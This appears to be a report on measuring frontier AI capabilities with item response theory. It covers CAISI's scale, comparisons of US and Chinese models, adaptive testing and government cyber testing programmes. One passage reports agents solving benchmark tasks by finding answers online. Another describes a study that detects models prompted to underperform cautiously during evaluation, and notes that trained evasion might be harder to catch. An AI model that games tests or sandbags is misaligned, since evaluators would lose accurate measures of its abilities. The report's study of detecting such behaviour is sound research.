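The benchmarks differ greatly in size. One mathematics test has 30 problems, while CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of capture-the-flag challenges that CAISI assembled from a university's security training platform, has 285. To keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, in May CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. If the mathematics and cyber domains have the same number of benchmarks, a problem on the 30-item test counts 9.5 times as much as a challenge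 on the 285-item test.

Because a one-parameter statistical model uses only total scores, AI models that take the same tests should rank in the same order on the scale as they do by weighted average. In the published results, averaged by domain, GPT-5.5 scored about 83%, Claude Opus 4.6 about 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 63%, which matches their order on the scale.

IRT is useful when models have taken different tests. GPT-5.4 mini has no score on the abstract reasoning test because of technical problems with the run, and older models took older benchmarks. CAISI can use models that took both kinds of test to compare the tests' difficulty, and so place all the models on one scale.

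For agent tasks, CAISI uses a simple scaffold called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. It limits each run to 1 million "weighted tokens" on CTF-Archive-Diamond and on PortBench, its private software test, and to 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. The weights roughly follow what tokens cost:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is usually the largest of these numbers, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads 400,000 different tokens, for a total input of 20 million tokens including rereading. That comes to 792,000 weighted tokens, which is within CAISI's limit of 1 million. The limit is therefore much less strict than it looks next to AISI's limits, which count tokens without weights.

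### What the points mean

CAISI reports ability in points like those of the Elo system for rating chess players. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving any given task, so

odds ratio = 10^(gap in points / 400)

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only the gaps between scores are meaningful. In May, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1260 ± 28, Opus 4.6 at 999 ± 27, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749 ± 46 (95% confidence intervals). The table converts three of the gaps into odds and pass rates.

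| Stronger and weaker model | Gap (points) | Odds ratio | Stronger model's pass rate where the weaker has 50% | Where the weaker has 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 | 261 | 4.5 | 82% | 98.8% |
| Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 199 | 3.1 | 76% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini | 51 | 1.3 | 57% | 96.2% |

These odds ratios apply to single tasks, and the ratio calculated from total benchmark scores can be much smaller. Suppose Opus 4.6 has a 95% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and a 5% chance on each of the rest, for a total score of 50%. With 4.5 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would score 98.8% on the easy half and about 19% on the hard half, or 59% overall. The odds ratio calculated from the two totals would be 1.4.

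The estimates do not clearly separate DeepSeek V4 Pro from GPT-5.4 mini. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for DeepSeek's lead runs from about −3 to 105 points. At the low end, the two models have roughly equal odds of solving a given task, and at the high end, DeepSeek's odds are 1.8 times GPT-5.4 mini's. DeepSeek also scored higher on six of the eight benchmarks that both models took and was level on the other two, although three of the six are similar mathematics tests.

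CAISI used the near-tie to compare costs. GPT-5.4 mini was the only US model that neither performed significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor cost significantly more per token. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. If DeepSeek is actually 100 points stronger, this comparison understates its value for money.

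### Ties and gaps among the same models

The July results show how much the choice of test matters. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, so a 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 99.5 ± 0.5 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
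| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 97.7 ± 1.0 | 96.4 ± 1.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 95.0 ± 3.5 | 98.7 ± 0.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
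| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |

GLM-5.2, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are nearly tied on OTIS-AIME, a set of 30 hard high-school problems. Their scores are consistent with 207, 204 and 209 correct answers out of 210, if each model attempted every problem seven times. On PortBench, a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden checks that the new versions pass. The same three models scored 41.7%, 60.7% and 80.1% on PortBench, and both gaps of about 19 points are statistically significant.

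GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview tied on The Last Ones and are also close on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. But Mythos Preview leads by 16.5 points on ExploitBench, where models build working attacks on a browser component. The two models therefore probably differ in at least one skill that matters for cyberattacks, which their tie on The Last Ones didn't show.

The certainty of that difference depends on the standard errors, which look too small for ExploitBench. Each of its 41 tasks has 16 milestones, and the published errors are about what one gets by treating every milestone in three runs as an independent result, 1,968 in all. But a model usually needs to reach the early milestones before the later ones. If all the milestones in a task were always reached or missed together, the standard error would be nearer 8 points than 1, and a gap of 16.5 points would not be significant. The correct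 standard error is probably somewhere in between. GLM-5.2's score changed from 21.4% in the July report to 24% in the later assessment by UK AISI and CAISI. If the errors were as small as those published, chance would produce a change that large only about one time in 20.

### What saturated tests still contribute

The three mathematics tests barely help rank the leading models. Averaged over all three, GLM-5.2, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are within 0.7 points of each other. GLM-5.2 scores 98.6% on OTIS-AIME and 39.3% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. In IRT, an attempt at a task that a model solves 98.6% of the time gives about a seventeenth as much information as an attempt at a task it solves 39.3% of the time.

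The six older benchmarks are worth keeping because they still help to measure weaker models, even though they do little to rank the best ones. CAISI's charts show progress over time, with trend lines that start at OpenAI's o1, from 2024. An early model that fails nearly all of PortBench might solve half of an older test, so the older test shows how far it is from other early models. Without such tests, many early models would tie near zero and CAISI could not estimate how fast the frontier has moved.

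Saturated tests can also distort an estimate. In a one-parameter model, missing an easy problem lowers the total as much as missing a hard one, and the equal weights make each problem on a short mathematics test count heavily. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt from GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. No two models in the July table differ by that much on any mathematics test. Since mathematics had a fifth of the weight in May, a change of that size would move a model's overall average by 1 or 2 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini were about 2 points apart on the domains they shared.

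### Why Kimi K3's interval is wider

CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber ability. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 in July, the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They estimated Kimi K3's place on the cyber scale from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' estimates came from more tasks and more kinds of cyber work.

Much of the extra width in the interval comes from the number of tasks. GLM-5.2 attempted the 41 ExploitBench tasks and the 285 CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges, 326 in all. If every task carried the same amount of information, an interval based on 41 tasks would be about 2.8 times as wide as one based on 326.

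More attempts at ExploitBench would narrow Kimi K3's interval but would not measure its other cyber skills. A model's relative standing can differ between benchmarks. GPT-5.5, for example, is far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but 5 points ahead on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a lead within the margin of error. An evaluator using only one of these benchmarks would have judged GPT-5.5 either clearly weaker than Mythos Preview in cyber ability or level with it, depending on the benchmark. Kimi K3's results could vary in a similar way, and its interval does not account for that. Its result on The Last Ones, which is not part of the estimate, is at least consistent with it being stronger than GLM-5.2 and weaker than the leading US models.

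### What one number leaves out

GLM-5.2's rank depends on the subject. CAISI (2026) found it similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. But in software engineering, it scored 41.7% on PortBench, where Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in May. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are therefore tied for someone worried about cyberattacks, but not for someone choosing a programming assistant.

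DeepSeek V4 Pro's results are just as uneven. It was level with Opus 4.6 in science and 3 points ahead in mathematics, but 14 points behind in cyber, 17 in abstract reasoning and about 10 in software. Its lower overall position comes entirely from the last three domains, and it would have ranked above Opus 4.6 if CAISI had counted only science and mathematics.

The one-parameter model also assumes that all tasks have the same discrimination, an assumption that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected for all eight of their safety benchmarks. CAISI says it uses the model because it is simple and has "strong predictive performance", but neither report compares that performance with that of other statistical models, so readers cannot judge the second reason.

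The published scores give some reason for doubt. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 has 4.5 times Opus 4.6's odds of success on every task in CTF-Archive-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. Yet it beat Opus 4.6 by 25 points on the first (71% to 46%) and only 2 on the second (81% to 79%). This could happen under CAISI's assumptions if nearly all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were either very easy or very hard for both models. It could also happen if success on those tasks depended less on general ability. Task-by-task results could distinguish between these explanations, but total scores can't.

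DeepSeek V4 Pro's cyber score of 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the same as GPT-5.4 mini's, is partly a statistical estimate. DeepSeek attempted only a subset of the challenges, and CAISI used IRT to estimate its score on the full set. The estimate adds no evidence beyond the challenges DeepSeek attempted, and CAISI reports neither how many it attempted nor a margin of error. If the calculation drew on DeepSeek's strong results in mathematics and science, it may have overstated the model's cyber ability. It could equally have understated a skill that the attempted challenges didn't require.

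### Private tests and the advance commitment

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, which suggests that it ran the model correctly. The disagreement therefore comes mainly from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro did worse on three benchmarks that DeepSeek's report had not featured: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

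CAISI says that it committed to its suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks for their results. That answers the suspicion that it looked for tests on which a Chinese model would do badly, but the suite may still have been an unfair choice to begin with. The suite also changes. By July, the published results no longer included ARC-AGI-2 and had added ExploitBench, so the overall estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 come from different sets of tests.

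Private tests are useful because developers can't train on them and agents can't look up the answers. When CAISI reviewed its own test logs, it found that agents had solved some Cybench challenges by finding solutions online, and that on SWE-bench Verified some had looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to repair. Such shortcuts could make a weaker model tie with a stronger one.

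GLM-5.2 was about 4 points behind Opus 4.6's May score on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 18 points behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Exposure to the public test could explain the difference, but so could a real weakness in the longer work that PortBench requires. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but neither it nor anyone else outside CAISI can examine the PortBench tasks to contest the lower ranking. The lack of outside scrutiny matters more because NIST also gives CAISI the job of assessing international competition in AI, so CAISI's findings about Chinese models have political weight.

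In May CAISI promised an in-depth description of PortBench and, "in the near future", a fuller account of its statistical method. NIST's list of the centre's publications in early December included neither. Keller and colleagues' guide to statistical models covers related methods, but it predates that promise and doesn't describe this scale. The appendix to the July report adds that CAISI fits the overall and cyber scales separately and draws its trend lines through models that set a new national record. It doesn't explain how a formula for pass-or-fail results handles partial scores from PortBench and ExploitBench, or how CAISI calculates the confidence intervals. Without those details, outsiders can't reproduce the estimates even for the public tests.

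### The dispute over the eight-month gap

CAISI measures how many months a model lags behind the US frontier by finding when the frontier was at the same level of ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. Other estimates of the lag use different tests and often compare different groups of models.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five domains | about 8 months |
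| DeepSeek's own results | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, benchmarks it selected | about 2 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the US model it matched overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the US model it matched in cyber | about 4 months |

On Epoch AI's own index of general capability, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For cyber ability alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch AI index to compare GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, with earlier closed models. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber.

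Sampling error explains little of this disagreement. If GPT-5 scored about 800 points, like DeepSeek V4 Pro, the US frontier rose by about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, the ±28-point margin on DeepSeek's score equals only about ±half a month. The six-month difference between CAISI's estimate and DeepSeek's comes from the choice of benchmarks. A narrow confidence interval on the scale therefore doesn't guarantee a precise gap in months, because the interval is calculated for a fixed set of tests.

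News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10–15% over the previous year. By October it was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). If these figures compare benchmark scores, they will shrink as the benchmarks saturate, even if the gap in ability stays the same. In CAISI's May results, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96% on one mathematics test and were 6 points apart on GPQA Diamond, but on the full scale GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were 14 times DeepSeek's. Not everyone expects the gap to keep closing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind,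 partly because of export controls.

For dangerous capabilities, the cyber estimates are more relevant than the overall ones, and they agree better. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on its cyber scale, and AISI independently matched the same two models on its short cyber tasks. The institutes used different tasks and statistics, so a flaw in either one's method is unlikely to explain the match. On AISI's cyber ranges, however, GLM-5.2 was closer to the older Opus 4.5, and CAISI's cyber scale does not include a range. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that Z.ai's next model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. GLM-5.3 came out four months later, but Barry's index puts it 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Two models can both be able to build complete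 attacks and still differ in how reliably they do it.

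## Whether item response theory works for AI models

CAISI's scale depends on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, where thousands of people may answer a few dozen questions. AI evaluation has few test-takers and many items. CAISI fits its one-parameter model to the results of 35 AI models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a four-parameter version to the answers of 12 models to 41,871 items, so it estimated four properties of each item from 12 right-or-wrong answers.

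A shortage of test-takers harms estimates of difficulty more than estimates of ability, because an item's difficulty is estimated only from the models that attempted it, while a model's ability is estimated from its answers to every item. If each test-taker has an even chance of solving an item, the standard error of its difficulty in the one-parameter model is about 0.06 with 1,000 test-takers and about 0.37 with 29.

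AI models are also less independent than exam candidates, because developers release many versions of the same model. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examined a leaderboard of 1,000 models and found only 869 distinct ones, from 50 combinations of model family and size. This repetition did little harm to the item estimates because there were so many models, but it inflated any statistic that counted models. An evaluator with 30 models, several of them closely related, can tolerate less repetition.

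The abilities of AI models may also be unevenly spread. Many estimation methods assume that abilities follow a bell curve, but a typical comparison has a cluster of leading models and a few scattered weaker ones. Zhou and colleagues tested eight strong models and four weak ones, because strong models alone would have solved most items.

### What 18,000 simulated conditions showed

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much these differences matter. They used item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks to simulate test results under three common IRT models. Because they knew the true values behind the simulated results, they could check how well four estimation tools recovered those values.

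Two of the four tools are classical: marginal maximum likelihood, which estimates the item parameters while averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameter values. The other two are variational inference, which approximates the answer faster, and the neural network that Zhou and colleagues designed.

Across 18,000 conditions, Jiang and colleagues found that classical tools for item response theory (IRT) can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Tools that can handle large benchmarks may give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there are few models or their abilities don't follow a bell curve. Both are often true in comparisons of frontier models. Jiang and colleagues conclude that IRT's reliability depends on the number of models and on diagnostic checks, but they don't reject the method.

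The neural network did well in its designers' own tests. It predicted 80% of held-out answers correctly, compared with about 72% for traditional methods. When Zhou and colleagues used it to rank the 12 models on two separate parts of the test data, the rankings were identical. But for three of the four traditional methods, the two rankings differed on only one of the 66 pairs of models, so a stable order was easy to get from this mix of strong and weak models. A stable ranking can also depend on differences too small to establish. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) added uncertainty estimates to the network and found that only a small fraction of the pairs on a standard 12-model leaderboard were statistically distinguishable.

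To check their item estimates, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding priors that make extreme values unlikely raised the figures to 68% and 76%, which means that some of the top items' apparent discrimination was still due to chance.

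This instability is an argument for CAISI's one-parameter model, which doesn't estimate discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the assumption of equal discrimination, but the one-parameter model still scored better on seven of their eight benchmarks under a criterion that heavily penalises extra parameters, which they attribute to the size of the penalty. With 35 AI models instead of 192, an evaluator has even less data for estimating discrimination, so the one-parameter model may be the better choice even though it falsely assumes equal discrimination.

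### Adaptive testing

Adaptive testing uses IRT to give each test-taker the items that are most informative at its level. Hofmann and colleagues call their version for AI models Fluid Benchmarking. They first used the results of 102 existing models to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination. Every new model starts with the same item. After each answer, the software re-estimates the model's ability and picks the unused item that is most informative at that estimate. A right answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one.

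The test can end after a fixed number of items or once the standard error is small enough. In one example, testing stopped when the error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. That took about 20 items for a model early in its training and more than 80 for the same model midway through.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six models, each at 61 to 94 stages of training, using six benchmarks. They measured validity by how far a model's predicted rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another that tests the same skill. They measured variance by how much a model's score changed from one stage to the next. Lower is better on both measures.

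| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Score jumps, 10 items | Score jumps, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, scored by pass rate | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, scored by IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, scored by IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Most of the gain in validity came from scoring with IRT, and that gain was small by 500 items. Adaptive selection reduced score jumps at every test length, and even at 500 items it halved them. Earlier critics wrote of a "false promise of item response theory" because short tests built with it made scores less stable. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for fixed tests. Score jumps were 30.5 with one fixed set of 100 items, 19.8 with 100 random items and 6.1 with 100 adaptively selected items.

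The method also avoided items with wrong answer keys, which tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, a set of 100 random items contained an average of 0.75 mislabeled items, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

### When no hard items exist

Adaptive testing can only choose from the items an evaluator already has. Hofmann and colleagues tested models that were still in training, most of them small, so their benchmarks had suitable items at nearly every level. The best models have fewer suitable items. Zhou and colleagues found that even challenging benchmarks had items with a difficulty of around 1, which is too easy for models with abilities above 3.

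With a discrimination of 1, a model of ability 3 solves an item of difficulty 1 about 88% of the time. If the test has nothing harder, the evaluator needs 2.4 times as many items to estimate the model's ability equally precisely as if the items' difficulty matched it. For a model of ability 5, the evaluator needs 14 times as many. Adaptive selection would find the hardest items quickly, then run out of them and move to easier ones. METR's earlier suite had only five tasks of 16 hours or more for it to select.

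Hofmann and colleagues explain that the fitted IRT model gives effectively the same maximum difficulty to every item that no earlier model solved. If two new models are stronger than any in the original set, the test soon reaches these items, and the difficulty estimates don't distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones. The evaluator can still count how many each model solves, but needs new data to convert the difference into a reliable gap in ability. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the item estimates regularly.

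Researchers can find the difficulty levels where a benchmark lacks items, though someone still has to write items to fill those gaps. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates difficulties from up to 32 attempts per model at each item, then measures how far a benchmark departs from an even spread of difficulty and how wide its largest gap is.

### Short tests of safety behaviour

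Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied adaptive testing to eight safety benchmarks, using results from up to 192 models. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptive items estimated the full scores with 18–34% less error than ten random items and cut the cost of running the benchmarks by 97–99%. They also ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage over random selection shrank as the tests grew longer, and at 50 items random selection estimated the full scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

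The benchmarks mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones that look harmful, and tells the truth. None of them measures dangerous capability, and a model that always refuses to help with an attack may still be able to carry one out. Each benchmark also has hundreds of short prompts, whereas CyBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, has 40 tasks.

Ranking a broad group of models is also much easier than separating the top two, and this group ranged from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. The team's fixed 25-item test estimated TruthfulQA scores with a typical error of about 5 percentage points, which could easily hide the gap between two leading models.

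When the study compared models two at a time, a 40-item test could tell apart 99.5% of 8,911 pairs on at least one benchmark. The remaining 41 pairs had closely matched abilities on all eight benchmarks, but the two models in a typical pair still got different results on 1,052 of the 5,067 items, or 21%. Some of these differences are noise, since repeating the questions with the same model changed the results on a median of 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on another. But no two models in the whole group differed on fewer than 284 items, even though 24 of the 41 matched pairs were versions or sizes of models from the same developer.

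Answer patterns can also reveal some deliberate distortions of a score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extremely cautious during an evaluation, either on every item or only on some. They looked for results that were improbable given each model's estimated ability, such as failures on easy items combined with successes on hard ones. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, this caught at least 80% of the models that were cautious on only some items. It caught only 35% of those that were cautious throughout, because their results looked like those of ordinary models with a different ability. Also comparing each model's ability estimate with an earlier one raised detection to 94–97%. These models were prompted to be cautious, and a model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch.

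### One ability and independent items

Most of these methods assume that a single ability explains a model's results. That assumption failed across the eight safety benchmarks, where one factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities and three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which lowered their scores on a different benchmark. Averaging all eight scores partly cancels these effects, so a model that refuses often could tie with one that rarely refuses.

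The assumption held up better on Humanity's Last Exam. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) analysed the answers of 29 models to 428 text-only questions. The exam's eight subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers, close to the 3.1% in simulations that assumed a single ability. But the models' rankings differed more between subjects than they did in the simulations, with a median correlation of 0.43 compared with 0.68. A single scale may therefore describe the exam fairly well overall but miss a difference between models in the subject that matters for a particular risk.

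IRT also assumes that, once ability is taken into account, success on one item doesn't affect the chance of success on another. Separate exam questions can come close to meeting this assumption, but the linked steps of a cyberattack usually don't. Counting the steps as separate items makes the standard error too small, as it probably did on ExploitBench, so models that should count as tied may appear to differ.

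Treating the whole attack as one item avoids this error but leaves the evaluator with very few items. Stanford AIMS Lab also writes in its textbook on AI measurement that performance on such tasks depends as much on the scaffold as on the model. Bulut analyzed coding agents and found that the scaffold mattered much less, but in either case the test-taker is the model and scaffold together.

### Wrong answer keys and items that everyone solves or fails

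Near the ceiling, the few items that leading models fail decide their order, so mistakes in the answer key matter more. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such mistakes in seven benchmarks of multiple-choice questions and preferences between answers. They tested 114 models, chosen so that no two had very similar patterns of right and wrong answers, and used the four-parameter model:

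p = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here d is the highest pass rate an extremely able model could reach on the item. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. If the item fits better with d set to 0, stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to reject the official answer, which suggests that the answer is wrong. In one case, the official answer was a response claiming that Japanese women are expected to take the lead in business meetings.

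According to the study's reference labels, 95% of the 200 items with the strongest signal had wrong keys. The labels came from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models. The method also relies on strong models disagreeing with the key, so the method and the labels could share the same mistakes. Because checking the keys in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, requires specialists, Land and Bikel assumed they were all correct. Biology evaluators face the same difficulty. When all the best models disagree with the official answer to a hard virology question, the key may be wrong or the question may be too hard for them, and the pattern of results isn't enough to tell which.

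Items that every model solves or every model fails have no finite difficulty estimate without a prior, so researchers often drop them. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items, 8% of the total, because all the generative models gave the same answer. Sharma and colleagues removed 85 of their 513 questions because all 29 models failed them. If the answer keys are correct, those 85 questions are the most likely to separate stronger models in future.

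Items that nearly all models solve or nearly all fail stay in the analysis, but their difficulty is very uncertain. If 29 of 30 equally able models solve an item, the exact 95% interval for the pass rate runs from 83% to 99.9%, which corresponds to a range of about 5.5 units of difficulty. If 15 solve it, the range is about 1.6 units. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), a study of models that imitate students, describes a similar problem in which difficulty estimates become unreliable when test-takers are too alike, especially for easy items.

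These problems affect even tests with low scores. In Sharma and colleagues' final analysis, the exam's precision dropped sharply at the level of the two or three strongest models, even though average accuracy on the questions was 17% and the exam seemed to have plenty of room for higher scores. Exactly where precision dropped is uncertain, because the item estimates changed with the calculation's random starting point. Between 14% and 26% of items got implausibly high discrimination values, depending on the run. The same models came out strongest across runs, so the order at the top was more stable than the scale.

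### Item-level results and secrecy

Researchers could check many of these assumptions if evaluators published results for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues that evaluators should do this by default. It presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The archive also records the conditions of each test.

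One of the paper's examples is a task in the bAbI benchmark that is meant to test deduction with questions about which animal another animal fears. When the researchers grouped items by how models performed on them, the groups largely matched the correct answers. For instance, all 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group. Models' scores therefore partly reflected which animal they tended to name, so two models could have the same total score on this task without being equally good at deduction.

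For dangerous capabilities, item-level results would show whether two tied models solve the same tasks. They would also let researchers combine results from several evaluators, which would ease the shortage of tested models. Combining results would help less at the frontier, where only a few developers produce models and many of those models are closely related.

The main objection the position paper addresses is that releasing items lets developers train on them. The paper responds that evaluators can hold some items back, give access only to verified researchers, or publish after a delay. It also argues that openness makes such training easier to detect. These answers are reasonable for ordinary benchmarks, but evaluators also keep dangerous capability tests secret because the content could help someone cause harm. A delay doesn't solve that problem, because a question about handling a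 dangerous virus may be just as useful to an attacker two years later. Verified access could address both problems, but outsiders would then have to trust the researchers the evaluator approved.

Publishing results without the questions would avoid most of the conflict. Land and Bikel's method and the basic IRT models need only a table of which AI models got which items right. With that table, outsiders could look for suspicious answer keys, test whether one ability explains the results and see where two tied models differ. They could not have diagnosed the bAbI problem from the table alone, because that also required the answers. And only someone with access to the questions could check whether a suspicious virology question was actually faulty.

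## How institutes build and renew harder tests

Item response theory can show where a test lacks hard items, but someone still has to write them. AISI has done so by building better-defended cyber ranges. In the United States, NIST publishes guidance on testing and hosts tests on private data, while security agencies run a separate process with classified benchmarks.

### Where each government effort stands

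After Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with NCSC. No model completed the hardest, Zero Energy, until AISI first tested the Astra models on it. A series is still more useful than a single range, because Zero Energy is now too easy for the Astra models but may be too hard for others, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI expects to test frontier models from developers other than OpenAI.

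NIST's draft guide AI 800-2 covers how to run tests well, not how to make them harder. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released the initial draft of the voluntary guide on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It accepts that automated benchmarks can't meet every aim of an evaluation, and it asked commenters when other methods are more useful.

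In NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), outside organisations supply a private dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment so that nobody can train on the data. NIST (2026) plans to publish a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty, and eventually wants hundreds of tests, some on sensitive but unclassified government data. When it published this plan on 24 July, it had three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes all three as image analysis tests, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme therefore offers no evidence yet about ties on dangerous capabilities.

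The classified process directly targets a dangerous capability, but little about it is public. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets it after consulting other officials. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

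*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the voluntary framework had met its 1 August deadline and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the White House declined to publish the framework, although it is unclassified. Later that month, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA was taking a key role in the testing programme. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

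IAPS, a think tank, had pointed out that the order left open how the government would decide which models were covered. The public still had no definition in October, when the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the process. It mainly objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard, while government agencies keep the final decision. It accepts that this would take extra time and money, but argues that these centres already have the secure facilities and staff.

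Secrecy has also affected CAISI. In June, Mahasenan (2026) reported in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* that the White House had told the centre to stop releasing public reports on advanced models. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July, so the restriction evidently did not stop every report. If two American models tie on the classified benchmarks, outsiders may never learn that they tied or why.

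Evaluators in different countries have started to agree on methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July that a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union had completed its first guidance document.

### Items above the best models' ability

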